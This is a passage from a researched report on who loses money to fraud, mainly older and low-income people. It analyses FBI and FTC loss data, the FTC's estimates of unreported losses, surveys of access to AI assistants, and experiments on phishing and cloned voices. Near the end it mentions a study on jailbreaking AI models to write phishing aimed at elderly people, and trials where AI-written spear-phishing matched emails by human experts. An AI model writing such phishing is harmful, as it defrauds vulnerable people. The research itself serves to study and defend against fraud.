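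Between 2024 and 2025, older people's complaints rose by 37 per cent and their losses by 59 per cent. Complaints about phishing or spoofing more than doubled to about 48,000 and made up nearly half of the increase in complaints, but they accounted for only 1 per cent of older people's losses. Many of them probably came from people who spotted a fake message and reported it. Most of the additional losses were from investment fraud, which took $3.5 billion from older people, up from $1.8 billion. The average loss in those cases rose only from about $194,000 to $208,000, so the growth came mainly from more people losing very large sums.

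In 2025, the FBI also counted AI-related complaints for the first time, recording 22,364 with losses of $893 million. People aged 60 and over filed 3,143 of them and lost $352 million, or about $112,000 per complaint, compared with $28,000 for everyone else. But they filed 14 per cent of the AI-related complaints, compared with 20 per cent of all complaints.

The FBI's count of AI-related complaints is not good evidence that AI-enabled fraud mostly spares older people. It includes only complaints that mention AI, and someone who believes a cloned voice has no reason to do so. In investment fraud, such complaints account for $632 million of the more than $8 billion lost, and the FBI thinks many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. If younger people recognise AI more readily, the count will miss older victims most. It may also include some frauds that used no AI, such as a fake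 share offer in an AI company. Victims reported only a little over $5 million in AI-related losses nationwide from emergency calls like the one Sharon Brightwell received.

### Complaints to the FTC

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, keeps its own complaint database. AARP explains that it overlaps with the FBI's, which covers internet crime, but covers consumer scams more broadly. People aged 60 and over reported losing about $3 billion in 2025, up from $600 million in 2020, according to the FTC's October 2026 report (described in Rijo, 2026, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*).

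That is less than half of the FBI's figure for the same age group. One reason is that only 46 per cent of fraud reports to the FTC state an age, so the $3 billion leaves out older victims who didn't give theirs. The FTC has also excluded FBI complaints from its age figures because the FBI uses different age bands, according to the previous edition of the report (FTC, 2025). Adding the two agencies' totals would double-count anyone who complained to both.

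*New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* (Novak, 2026) reports that losses above $100,000 made up 6 per cent of older people's loss reports in 2025 but 70 per cent of the dollars lost. *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (Inland News Today, 2026) puts the number of people who lost that much at 6,769, up from 1,136 in 2020. They lost about $310,000 on average, while the other 94 per cent lost about $8,000. Even the lower average is far above the median loss among older victims, which was $900 in 2024.

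An assistant that prevented every loss below $100,000 would therefore help 94 per cent of these victims but prevent only 30 per cent of the reported losses. Most of the money is lost to long-running investment and romance frauds and to impersonations of banks and government agencies, so stopping every fake shop and bogus parcel fee would barely reduce the total.

The fivefold rise is also hard to interpret. Between 2020 and 2024, older people's reports of losses under $10,000 rose by 39 per cent, while their reports of losses over $100,000 rose by 351 per cent. Easier reporting can account for some of any increase. The FTC cites work by the economists Grosz and Raval, who found that making its website easier to use brought in many more complaints, with the largest increase among older people.

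Complaints about the biggest losses often come from someone other than the victim. Novak quotes one about a Michigan woman in her seventies who lost $175,000 to a man posing as the actor Johnny Depp. The scammers had told her to keep the payments secret from her family, and her child wrote to the FTC. In 2024, relatives, carers and other people filed about 16 per cent of the reports on victims aged 80 and over. The median loss in those reports was $6,000, compared with $1,650 for all victims of that age. If an 85-year-old has no relative watching, a similar loss may go unreported.

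### From $3 billion to $119.5 billion

Because most victims never complain, the FTC also estimates how much older people actually lost. Its estimate for 2025 ranges from $13.3 billion to $119.5 billion, and the low and high figures would justify quite different policies.

The 2025 edition explains how the agency estimated that older people lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion in 2024. It first sorted the losses reported by people of all ages by size. For the upper estimate, it assumed that complaints captured 2.0 per cent of the money in losses under $1,000 and 6.7 per cent in larger ones, and divided the reported losses by those rates. For the lower estimate, it assumed instead that everyone who lost $10,000 or more had complained. It then assigned older people the same share of each size band as they had among reports that stated an age.

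The table reproduces the calculation with the agency's rounded inputs, which is why the upper total comes out slightly below the published one.

| Size of loss | Reported, all ages | Share from people 60 and over | Lower estimate for people 60 and over | Upper estimate for people 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $154 million | 22% | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $791 million | 28% | $3.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
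| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | 43% | $5.1 billion | $76 billion |
| Total | $12.8 billion | | $10.1 billion | $81 billion |

The two estimates differ only in the third row, which depends on the share of people losing $10,000 or more who report it to an agency. The FTC acknowledges that nobody knows this share. It is implausible that every victim reports, given the embarrassment involved. One in fifteen seems low for people who have lost their savings, but it is not absurd.

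The two reporting rates come from *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace* (Raval, 2018), which compares the customer lists of nine companies that regulators sued with the complaints about those companies. None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, so the rate for the row that matters most is an extrapolation. The 6.7 per cent rate is the simple average of only three companies' rates, which were 2.8, 2.9 and 14.4 per cent. Pooling their victims would give 3.9 per cent, which would raise the upper estimate by about 70 per cent.

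The rate for small losses is no more certain. It matches the average of the other six companies, one of which had a rate of 10.9 per cent while the rest were below 1 per cent. Without that company, the average falls from 2.0 to about 0.26 per cent, and the estimate of all Americans' losses in frauds under $1,000 rises from $8 billion to $60 billion. Complaints are least informative about small frauds, which can be serious for people with little money.

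The treatment of missing ages also has a large effect. If older people account for the same share of reports with and without an age, they lost about $5.3 billion of the money reported lost in 2024. That is more than twice that year's headline figure of $2.4 billion, even before adjusting for victims who didn't report their losses. Part of the increase comes from FBI complaints, which the FTC includes at this stage. The FTC thinks the assumption about age may be conservative.

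### Customer lists from court cases

In 2025, Mississippi's residents sent the FBI 172 complaints per 100,000 people and reported losing $26 per resident. Californians sent 296 per 100,000 and reported losing $93 per resident. Criminals may target Californians more because they are richer, or victims in Mississippi may be less likely to complain. Complaints alone cannot show which explanation is right, but a fraudulent company's customer list can, because it includes victims who never complained.

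Ideal Financial, one of the companies in Raval's study, bought applications for payday loans, which are small, expensive loans meant to last people until their next wages. It used the bank details on the forms to withdraw $30 or $40 from each applicant's account without permission. Raval matched about two million victims and 1,403 complaints to zip codes. Fewer than one victim in a thousand had complained.

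Raval then compared complaints with victims across 28,604 zip codes, controlling for income, education, age and other features of each area. For the same number of victims, an entirely Black area would file 61 per cent fewer complaints than an otherwise similar area with no Black residents. The equivalent gap for Hispanic areas was 43 per cent. The effect was statistically clear in six of the nine cases for Black areas and in five for Hispanic areas. Complaints per victim also rose by 31 per cent when an area's median income doubled.

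Raval leans towards explaining the gap by a general lack of trust in other people and institutions, but finds only limited evidence for this. In a long-running national survey, 39 per cent of white respondents said that most people can be trusted, compared with 16 per cent of Black and 17 per cent of Hispanic respondents. Distrust of government in particular is not a good explanation, because Black and Hispanic Americans were at least as likely as white Americans to say they trusted government officials, and complaints to the Better Business Bureau, a private body, showed a similar pattern. The gap also does not seem to arise because victims don't know they were defrauded or where to report it. Someone who has lost $2,000 to a fake business opportunity knows it and has good reason to find out where to complain, yet the gap for Black areas was even larger in those cases than in cases involving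 small sums.

In 2015, people in heavily Black areas filed only slightly more complaints per head than people in areas with few Black residents. But when Raval gave more weight to complaints from areas where victims tend not to complain, the estimated rate of victimisation in heavily Black areas was more than three times as high. This adjustment assumes that the pattern found for nine companies applies to every kind of complaint, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

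Raval (2021), in *Who is Victimized by Fraud?*, looked directly at victims in 23 FTC cases. There were more victims per head in areas that were more heavily Black, richer, older and more urban, and fewer in areas with more Hispanic residents, more graduates, larger households or better credit scores. The unusual combination of higher incomes and worse credit may suit some of these frauds. For example, a company selling $2,000 business coaching needs customers who can raise $2,000 and are anxious to earn more.

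Raval (2019), in *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers*, found more complaints per head in better-educated areas, whereas the court cases had fewer victims there. The comparison is not exact, because the complaints cover other consumer problems as well as fraud. Even so, anyone who used complaints to decide where to offer help would probably send too much of it to better-educated areas.

Victims also differ by type of fraud, because companies choose whom to approach. Majority-Black areas had 2.6 times the national rate of victims in the Ideal case and 2.9 times in another case involving payday loan applicants. In one of the business coaching cases, the rate in these areas was 22 per cent below the national average. Another company advertised holiday prizes on Spanish-language radio and television. Payday loan applicants are short of money, and applying puts their bank details up for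 sale. An AI assistant that monitored their accounts could catch an unexplained $30 withdrawal, but they are among the people least able to pay for such an assistant.

These cases are not a random sample of fraud. Raval's first study included only companies with at least 150 complaints against them, so a fraud that nobody reported could not appear. All the companies also kept records that a regulator could obtain, unlike an overseas caller with a cloned voice. Regulators use complaints to choose their targets, which could become a bigger problem if assistants begin to file them automatically. Agencies would then receive far more reports of frauds aimed at people with assistants, and might pursue those first.

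### What surveys find

Victimisation surveys reach people who never complained, though respondents still have to remember the fraud, recognise it as one and admit to it.

Aspen Digital's *2025 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2025) draws on a nationally representative survey of 2,158 American adults that Consumer Reports ran in April 2025. Nearly half had encountered a scam or cyberattack at some point, and about one in ten had lost money. Among those who had encountered one, Consumer Reports (2025) found that 29 per cent of people in the lowest-income households had lost money, compared with 10 per cent in the highest-income households. Also among those who had encountered one, 37 per cent of Black Americans had lost money, compared with 15 per cent of white Americans.

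A sample of this size would include perhaps 130 Black respondents who had encountered a scam, giving the 37 per cent figure a margin of error of around eight points either way. The gap is too large to be due to chance, and it also appeared a year earlier. Axios' *Online scammers duping 20% of the U.S. adults they encounter* (2024) reported that, among people in the 2024 survey who had encountered a scam, one-third of Black Americans, 30 per cent of Hispanic Americans and 13 per cent of white Americans had lost money. Lower incomes do not fully account for this, as Consumer Reports' *2024 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2024) found that the difference between racial and ethnic groups remained statistically significant after controlling for household income, age, gender and other characteristics.

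These percentages leave out everyone who did not report encountering a scam, so they can differ between groups that are equally likely to lose money. Suppose that five in every 100 rich people and five in every 100 poor people have lost money. If 50 of the rich remember encountering a scam, because they notice and recall the ones they deleted, but only 17 of the poor do, the rate among those who remember one is 10 per cent for the rich and 29 per cent for the poor. A threefold difference in noticing scams seems too large to be realistic, but a smaller difference would account for some of the reported gap.

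An earlier national survey avoids this problem by counting victims as a share of everyone. *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (Police and Security News, 2021) found that 1.67 per cent of Black people and 1.19 per cent of white people were victims of one of seven types of financial fraud that year. The rate was 2.19 per cent in a combined group of Native Americans, Pacific Islanders and people of two or more races. The rate for Black people was about 1.4 times the rate for white people, while the Consumer Reports figures imply a ratio of about 2.5. The surveys are eight years apart and define fraud differently, but both show that Black people are victims more often than white people, as do Raval's court cases.

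About 14 per cent of the victims in the 2017 survey reported the fraud. In the FTC's surveys of mass-market fraud, only 4.8 per cent of victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. In the latest of those surveys, half of the victims who gave an amount had lost $100 or less, which many people would not think worth a complaint.

### How often, how much and out of what

Older people appear to lose money to fraud less often than younger people, but to lose more each time. After adjusting for the size of each age group, the FTC found that people aged 60 and over filed fewer reports of lost money in 2024 than younger adults, but were nearly twice as likely to report losing more than $100,000. The lower frequency could partly reflect who files complaints. A general reluctance to complain is an unlikely explanation, because older people report scams they avoided much more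 often than younger people do, but shame after losing money might keep some from reporting it.

Raval's 23 cases had more victims in older areas, which does not fit this pattern neatly. But the cases included sellers of diet pills and of clothing that supposedly relieved arthritis, and left out much of the ordinary online shopping fraud that affects younger people. The data are also by neighbourhood, so the victims in an older area may not be its older residents.

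The type of fraud also differs by age. Novak reports that in the 2025 complaints, older people were more than four times as likely as younger people to report losing money to fake technical support, and 48 per cent more likely to report losing it to a romance scam. They were less likely to report losing money to online shopping fraud. In 2024, people aged 80 and over lost far more to scams that began with a phone call than to any others, while scams that began on social media cost older people as a whole the most. An assistant that screens calls would therefore suit an 85-year-old better than one that vets websites, while the reverse may be true for a 30-year-old. These figures don't show that older people are easier to fool, which would need to be tested in experiments.

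Older people also have more to lose. Novak notes that Americans aged 62 and over hold about 62 per cent of the country's wealth. In the FBI complaints that state an age, people aged 60 and over account for about 46 per cent of the losses. Per dollar of wealth, people under 60 reported losing nearly twice as much as people 60 and over. This comparison is rough, because the age bands do not quite match and a few very rich people own a large part of the wealth in every generation. An 80-year-old also lacks the decades that a 35-year-old has to earn the money back.

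Victims who pay by bank transfer or similar methods usually have weaker refund rights than those who pay by credit card, so their losses are more likely to be permanent. The Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the American central bank, reports that over 60 per cent of victims of fraud that didn't involve a credit card lost money in the latest incident. Only about half of those who lost money recovered all of it. Among those who didn't, half lost at least $500 and a quarter lost at least $2,500. Losing $500 can cause a household that lives from payday to payday to miss a rent payment.

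Dollar losses barely capture some of the harm. The FBI received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion in 2025, in which a criminal threatens to publish sexual images of the victim. Among victims whose age is known, just over half were under 30, but they accounted for only about a fifth of the money lost. Complainants aged 17 or younger reported extortion far more often than any other crime, but they rank last among age groups by money lost, with an average loss of $986 across all crimes.

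Which group fraud harms most depends on the measure used. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 retired homeowners with savings of $250,000 each, 20 people a year lose $10,000 each to fraud. In another of 1,000 low-paid workers with savings of $1,000 each, 50 people a year lose $800 each. The retirees lose five times as much money in total, but the workers are defrauded two and a half times as often, and each victim among them loses 80 per cent of their savings, compared with 4 per cent for a retired victim.

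An assistant that costs $80 a year and prevents half of these losses would prevent $100 a year in losses for the average retiree and $20 for the average worker, even though it would stop 25 of the 1,000 workers from losing most of their savings each year. So only the retirees, who are richer, would have a financial reason to buy it, as with the security system in the burglary model. A government that used reported dollar losses to decide who gets a free assistant would also put the retirees first.

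## Surveys of access: who has a capable assistant

Price is only one of the obstacles that low-paid worker faces. The worker also needs an internet connection, a phone or computer that can run the assistant, and a version that understands their language and is good enough to catch current scams. They also have to know how to use it, and trust it enough to act on its warnings and let it read their private messages.

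Modest differences at each step can produce a large difference at the end. Suppose that 95 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of another get past each of these six steps. If the steps are independent, 74 per cent of the first group end up protected, but only 26 per cent of the second. In practice the same people tend to fail several steps, so the second figure would be higher, though it could not exceed 80 per cent. This overlap also limits the effect of any single remedy. Free subscriptions, for example, would not protect someone who also lacks a good phone.

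Company totals are weak evidence about any of these steps. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, or about one in seven people in the world. But that count includes anyone who used its products that week for any purpose, such as drafting a cover letter, and many such uses don't involve an assistant that listens to the user's phone calls.

### Connections and devices

About 6.3 billion people, or 76 per cent of the world's population, use the internet and 2 billion do not, according to ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. In high-income countries 93 per cent of people are online, compared with 32 per cent in low-income countries. The share is 82 per cent in cities and 63 per cent in rural areas, and 79 per cent among men and 74 per cent among women.

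About 97 per cent of people live within reach of at least a 3G network, so roughly seven in eight people who are offline could connect if they had a suitable phone and could pay for data. In the least developed countries, the median price of a mobile data plan is 6.1 per cent of average national income per person, three times the usual affordability target.

Scammers can call or text people who are offline. In low-income countries, 57 per cent of people aged 10 and over own a mobile phone. Even allowing for the young children this figure excludes, scammers can probably call many people there who have no connection through which an assistant could check the caller's story. People who are online in those countries also use much less data, at 3.4 GB a month per mobile subscription compared with 20 GB in high-income countries. Checking a text message takes hardly any data, but sending a live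 call to a remote server for analysis requires a steady connection.

In rich countries, few people lack an internet connection, and those who do are mostly old and poor. ISPreview's *Ofcom Find 6 Percent of All UK Adults Still Do Not Have* (2026) reports that 6 per cent of British adults have no internet at home. Of these, 83 per cent are 65 or over, and 81 per cent live in households that market researchers class as C2DE, which broadly means manual workers, unemployed people and pensioners who rely on the state. Among adults who are online, 20 per cent have only a smartphone, so they cannot use an assistant that runs on a laptop.

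Smartphone ownership among Americans aged 50 and over rose from 55 per cent in 2016 to 90 per cent in 2025, according to AARP. But many keep their phones for a long time, and an old phone may not be able to run the newest defences. The most common reason they gave AARP for buying new technology, cited by 52 per cent, was to replace something old or broken. In 2024, about two in five told AARP that they had wanted to buy a device but decided not to because of inflation or financial pressure.

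### Who uses AI

The most detailed recent figures on AI use are American. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February 2026, found that 49 per cent use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT.

| Group | Use a chatbot | Have heard nothing about chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 66% | 5% |
| Aged 30–49 | 61% | 7% |
| Aged 50–64 | 42% | 11% |
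| Aged 65 and over | 23% | 30% |
| Lower income | 41% | 20% |
| Middle income | 49% | 10% |
| Upper income | 66% | 4% |

Age makes more difference than income, but these figures do not separate the effects of the two, which overlap because many retired people have low incomes. Education also matters. A 2025 analysis by Brookings, an American research institute, found that 57 per cent of all adults and 67 per cent of those with a degree had used generative AI for personal purposes, according to the marketing blog Digital Applied (2026).

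Black, Hispanic and white Americans use chatbots at similar rates (49, 49 and 46 per cent). The share is 70 per cent among Asian Americans, though the survey reached only those who speak English. Surveys of fraud victims found that Black Americans lose money more often than white Americans, but unequal use of chatbots is unlikely to be the reason, because the two groups use them about equally.

Older people who use chatbots are also less confident in using them. In Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026), about a quarter of chatbot users aged 65 and over were very or extremely confident in using one, compared with nearly half of users under 30. These confident users were 6 per cent of all people aged 65 and over. Only 7 per cent of people in that age group use a chatbot every day.

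British figures are similar. *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), a survey by the communications regulator Ofcom, reports that 54 per cent of adults and 79 per cent of those aged 16 to 24 use AI tools.

Other surveys give much higher figures for AI use because they count more things as AI. AARP's *Navigating the World of AI* (2026) found that only 23 per cent of Americans aged 50 and over had never used AI, but it let people count anything they thought of as AI, which for one respondent included Netflix recommendations. Neither definition is a good measure of who is protected, because a spam filter may protect someone who would say they have never used AI, and a daily ChatGPT user may have nothing that screens their calls.

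These surveys contain even less information about the quality of people's assistants. Pew's figures show which chatbots people use but not whether they pay for a better version. AARP asked people aged 50 and over about the uses of AI that would help them most, mainly health-related ones. Generally fewer than one in five would pay for such a service themselves, and most would use it only if it were free or covered by insurance. People might be more willing to pay to protect their savings, but the AARP figures give no particular reason to expect it.

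### Security tools and African users

Some people have a phone, a connection and a free security tool, but the tool was designed for other users. Gilda Rech Bansimba and Regis Freguin Babindamana, computer scientists in the Republic of Congo, built a free website where anyone can check a suspicious link, phone number, email address or company. They argue in *GuardSec* (2026) that nearly every major security tool is designed for users with a laptop, stable broadband, enough English to read a technical report and enough background to interpret it. One well-known tool, for example, returns separate verdicts from more than 70 virus scanners.

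They estimate that these assumptions exclude at least 80 per cent of Africa's internet users, but they show no calculation. Their closest evidence is that about 60 per cent of African internet access happens only on mobile devices. The estimate is also about specialist tools rather than chatbots, which can explain a suspicious message in plain words and in many languages. It is therefore a poor guide to how many Africans could use an AI assistant, though the basic complaint about specialist tools seems right.

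Bansimba and Babindamana cite research showing that fraud detectors trained on European or North American data miss more African frauds, with miss rates 18 to 24 percentage points higher. At that rate, a detector that misses 10 per cent of frauds in Europe would miss about 30 per cent in Africa. Common African frauds include intercepted mobile money payments and fake recruiters who target young graduates, and international databases are unlikely to list a local scammer's Congolese phone number. The same problem applies to AI assistants, so someone in Brazzaville could pay for the same assistant as someone in Berlin and get much weaker protection.

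A miss can also cost more relative to income. The average victim in Nigeria loses $425, according to the same paper, and typical earnings across much of sub-Saharan Africa are $200 to $400 a month.

GuardSec needs no account and works on a slow connection. In the evaluation it caught about 90 per cent of the malicious items, but the carefully labelled part of the test covered only 312 links and domains. Its interface is in English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and Bansimba and Babindamana acknowledge that Arabic and Swahili speakers remain underserved. It has had little use so far, with 5,520 logged interactions, some of them visits by Google's crawler, on a continent with 600 million internet users. It can also only help people who are already suspicious enough to look something up.

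### Security know-how

Before AI assistants existed, researchers were asking whether knowledge of online security varies with income and education. In 2016 Elissa Redmiles, Sean Kross and Michelle Mazurek surveyed 526 Americans and described a "digital divide" in which people with more skill and higher socioeconomic status got their security advice from different sources than people with fewer resources did. But when the same researchers analysed a telephone survey of 3,000 people a year later, less educated people reported no more security incidents than better educated people. Incidents were related to where people got their advice, regardless of income or education. Because people can report only the incidents they notice, the second survey doesn't establish that less educated people were as safe as better educated people.

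Newer British evidence also suggests that broad demographic labels predict skill poorly. In tests ISPreview describes, how widely people used the internet and how confident they felt about the task predicted their performance better than age alone. People aged 75 and over were the most likely to respond to a scam email safely, with little interaction. Those aged 25 to 44, who spend a lot of time online, were the most likely to mistake a fake social media profile for a real one.

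Overall, 82 per cent of online adults chose a safe response to the scam email, down from 88 per cent in 2022, though Ofcom warns that changes in its methods make the trend only indicative. About 14 per cent felt confident that they could spot scams but did not respond safely. This group needs an assistant that checks messages without being asked, because people who feel sure a message is genuine have no reason to ask a chatbot about it.

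### People who can't, people who won't, and people who can't alone

Pew also asked the half of American adults who never use chatbots why they don't. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most common major reason was lack of interest, which 60 per cent gave. Worries about personal information were a major reason for 54 per cent, doubts about accuracy for 45 per cent, and not knowing how to use a chatbot for 29 per cent. People could give more than one reason. Not knowing how is therefore a major obstacle for about 15 per cent of all American adults. Cost was not among the five reasons on offer, so the survey doesn't measure how many people are kept away by cost.

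Many people gave both lack of interest and not knowing how to use a chatbot as reasons. Counting minor reasons as well, 83 per cent cited lack of interest and 55 per cent cited not knowing how, so at least 38 per cent cited both. Some of these people might be interested if somebody showed them how a chatbot works.

People who are not interested in chatbots may still want protection. AARP found that 66 per cent of people aged 50 and over were interested in AI for fraud detection and financial planning. They generally preferred AI inside technology they already used to a separate new product, so some who would never open a chatbot might accept a phone that warns them about a caller. But a defensive assistant needs wider access than a chatbot, which receives only what its user types, and some of today's chatbot users would probably refuse to give that access.

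British adults without home internet are firmer in their refusal, and 82 per cent say nothing would prompt them to go online. Yet 45 per cent of these refusers had asked someone else to do something online for them in the past year, such as shopping, according to ISPreview. An assistant on the helper's phone might catch a fake shop, but it would not detect a scam call to the other person's landline. People who choose to stay offline still need protection, which would have to come from the phone company, the bank or another person.

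Other people own a suitable phone, perhaps with an assistant already on it, but cannot use it without help. Someone with dementia may forget a warning soon after reading it, or switch the assistant off because a caller tells them to. ISPreview points out that people can also lose digital skills, for instance after a stroke or a loss of sight, so someone who managed well at 70 may need help at 75.

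For this group, someone else has to receive the assistant's alerts or approve large payments. Gwern's great-aunt has a daughter who does this informally. People who live alone and have no trusted relative would need a paid carer, a charity or a bank to do it, and whoever does it also gains some power over the person's money.

Surveys of AI use cover nursing home residents, disabled people and people with advanced dementia particularly poorly. Gottfried and colleagues used a sample that represents only people living outside institutions, which excludes nursing home residents. They break down their results by sex, race, age, income and political party, but not by disability. People with advanced dementia would also struggle to complete the questionnaire, so the figure of 23 per cent of older Americans using chatbots may be too high for the whole age group.

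### Will the gap close by itself?

There is a reasonable case that access to capable assistants will spread. Companies give away basic versions of their chatbots, and the price of a given level of AI ability keeps falling. People can now talk to an assistant instead of typing, which should help those who find screens and menus difficult. Smartphones also once belonged mainly to younger and richer people, but nine in ten older Americans now have one.

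Connections are also getting cheaper. ITU reports that the world's median price for a mobile data plan has fallen to 1.2 per cent of national income per person. In 2026 landlocked developing countries and small island states met the 2 per cent affordability target for the first time. The number of people offline fell by about 100 million in a year.

The table's figures for AI use are harder to interpret. They come from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which gives the share of Americans who have used ChatGPT in each year.

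| Year | Aged 18–29 | Aged 65 and over | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 33% | 4% | 29 points | 8.3 |
| 2024 | 43% | 6% | 37 points | 7.2 |
| 2025 | 58% | 10% | 48 points | 5.8 |
| 2026 | 61% | 19% | 42 points | 3.2 |

The gap has shrunk every year as a ratio, but in percentage points it grew until 2025 and then narrowed a little. A change in the question's wording may account for some of that. For chatbots of any kind, the difference between the youngest and oldest groups was 43 points in both 2024 and 2026.

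For protection, the percentage-point difference is more informative because it shows how many more people in one group go without. Among people aged 65 and over, use of any chatbot rose from 12 to 23 per cent in about 18 months. At that rate, they would reach the current level of people under 30 in about six years, or early 2032. Adoption of new technologies often speeds up midway, so this could happen sooner. But only 5 per cent of current non-users think it very or extremely likely that they will start within a year, while 67 per cent think it unlikely.

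The later years of a six-year wait for protection could be the worst, if displacement concentrates attacks on the people still waiting as it concentrated car thefts in Mexico.

The evidence on spoken interfaces is also mixed. Smart speakers have been available for about a decade, yet only 24 per cent of Americans aged 65 and over have one, compared with 41 per cent of those aged 30 to 49. Ownership is 46 per cent among upper-income adults and 27 per cent among lower-income adults. A voice assistant on a phone someone already owns avoids the cost of an extra device, so it may spread further. Privacy worries, which many non-users have, would still be an obstacle, and an assistant that listens to calls may well increase them.

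Free versions leave other obstacles in place. In *Beyond Automation*, Lin (2025) argues that the free trials of paid AI services that companies have offered in India do little about unreliable broadband and old devices. Lin distinguishes nominal access to AI from the ability to use it regularly and well. Lin argues this point without measuring it, but it fits the ITU figures. In the least developed countries, someone can have a free assistant and still be unable to afford the data to run it all day.

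Falling prices also help attackers. By 2028 a free assistant may be as good as the best paid one of 2026, but it will have to handle the scams of 2028. The smartphone precedent is therefore only partly reassuring, because an assistant that isn't updated becomes less effective as scams improve, whereas a five-year-old phone still makes calls as well as it did when new.

### What nobody has asked

None of these surveys measured how many people use an assistant for protection. Pew Research Center asked about nine uses of chatbots, from searching for information to companionship, but not about checking whether a message is a scam. Some people who use chatbots for this may have counted it as searching for information. AARP asked whether older people were interested in AI for fraud detection, but not whether they had it.

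The available figures on chatbot use and fraud losses also come from surveys of different people, so they can't show whether a 70-year-old with an assistant loses less than a neighbour without one. A better survey would ask the same people whether they have an assistant, which version it is, what it can read and block, who else gets its alerts, and how much they have lost to fraud in the past year. It would need to include care home residents and let a relative or carer answer for people who cannot.

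Careful people may be more likely to install an assistant, so it would also help to follow the same people for several years and compare each person's losses before and after they got one.

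## Experiments on people: who is deceived by AI-made messages, voices and persuasion

Experiments can test whether some people are easier to deceive than others, because researchers give everyone the same deception and count who falls for it. Loss figures cannot show this, because victims may just have encountered more scams.

When researchers send phishing emails to people's real inboxes, older people tend to be fooled more often. The evidence on age and AI-generated voices conflicts, and experiments on AI persuasion have found few clear differences between groups. People over 70 lose the most money per fraud, but most tests of AI-made deception have included few of them.

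### Phishing emails written by people

In a trial that Tian Lin and colleagues published in 2019, volunteers received one spear-phishing email a day for three weeks while a browser plugin recorded which sites they visited. Oliveira, Rocha and colleagues report in *Age-Related Vulnerabilities to Social-Engineering Attacks* that 100 participants were aged 18 to 37 and 58 were aged 62 to 89. TED's *Why we fall for phishing emails and how we can protect ourselves* reports that 43 per cent clicked at least once and 11.9 per cent more than once. Women aged 62 and over were significantly more susceptible than any other group. Unless the repeat clickers clicked very often, about 3 per cent of the emails drew a click, but that risk adds up quickly for someone who gets one every day.

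Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues (2024), in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, tested 182 adults aged 18 to 90 in two ways. They sent two phishing emails a day to participants' personal inboxes for 30 days without telling them, and recorded whether each person opened any, clicked a link or typed in information. They also asked participants to rate how suspicious 40 emails looked, half of them genuine. Older people did worse on both tests, even after allowing for education, income and knowledge of computers. But the two scores were only weakly correlated (0.21), so people's skill at rating emails accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in how they responded to the phishing emails in their own inboxes.

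That weak link may be why laboratory studies of age disagree. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues cite one in which older people detected more phishing emails than younger people, and another in which younger people were more likely to give sensitive information to fake websites. But the field experiments they review consistently found older people more vulnerable.

Text messages show a similar split. According to the review *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026), people of different ages could tell fake messages from real ones about equally well in the laboratory, but people over 45 responded to more of the fake ones in real-world tests. They also felt more comfortable with genuine messages, so they may have been less guarded.

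Young people are also vulnerable to phishing. *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018) reports that 55 per cent of 1,350 students at one university clicked on phishing emails sent to them as a test. The rate ranged from 42 to 78 per cent across three experiments with different messages. Sommestad and Karlzén, in *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility*, found an average click rate of 21 per cent across 48 papers. Click rates from separate trials are a poor way to compare age groups, because the message can affect the rate more than who receives it.

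### When AI writes the email

AI can now write phishing emails about as well as skilled people can. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports a trial in which 12 per cent of people clicked on the ordinary phishing emails used as a control. The rate was 54 per cent for both emails by human experts and fully automated AI emails, and 56 per cent for AI emails that a person could edit. People who were never worth an expert's time, and so would have received only ordinary phishing emails, can now be sent ones about as effective as an expert's.

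Those rates are averages for each whole group, so they don't show who was easiest to fool. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) reports a trial on 108 older volunteers in California, about 11 per cent of whom clicked on an AI-written email.

These emails seem to work largely because they include personal details. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared AI-written emails based on people's public social media posts with phishing emails from an industry archive. Participants with moderate knowledge of phishing rated the AI emails as more realistic (4.17 against 3.77) and less suspicious. The more personal an AI email seemed, the less suspicious they found it. They were only rating examples, so nobody could be tricked. Still, the result suggests that posting a lot about oneself could become a risk factor, which would put some young people at more risk than older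 people.

### Cloned voices

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether both came from the same person, without mentioning AI. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners answered "same" about 80 per cent of the time. They rarely did so for two different people with similar voices, so they weren't simply answering "same" to every pair. Another 300 listeners, who knew that some clips were AI-generated, correctly identified 61 per cent of the clones and 67 per cent of the real voices, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

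The listeners were between 18 and 77, and their age had no significant effect on either task. If accuracy changes steadily with age, the margin of error in the second task allows for a fall of at most about four percentage points across a 40-year age difference. But the average listener was 35 and few can have been over 65, so the study could have missed a sharp drop in accuracy at 75.

Herrmann and Cui (2025), in *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function*, found that older listeners more often mistook a computer voice for a human one. They played sentences spoken by humans or by Google's WaveNet, a system that reads text aloud in stock voices, to 58 people aged 22 to 38 and 60 people aged 54 to 79. In a second experiment with 161 people, the average older listener did worse than about 84 per cent of the younger ones.

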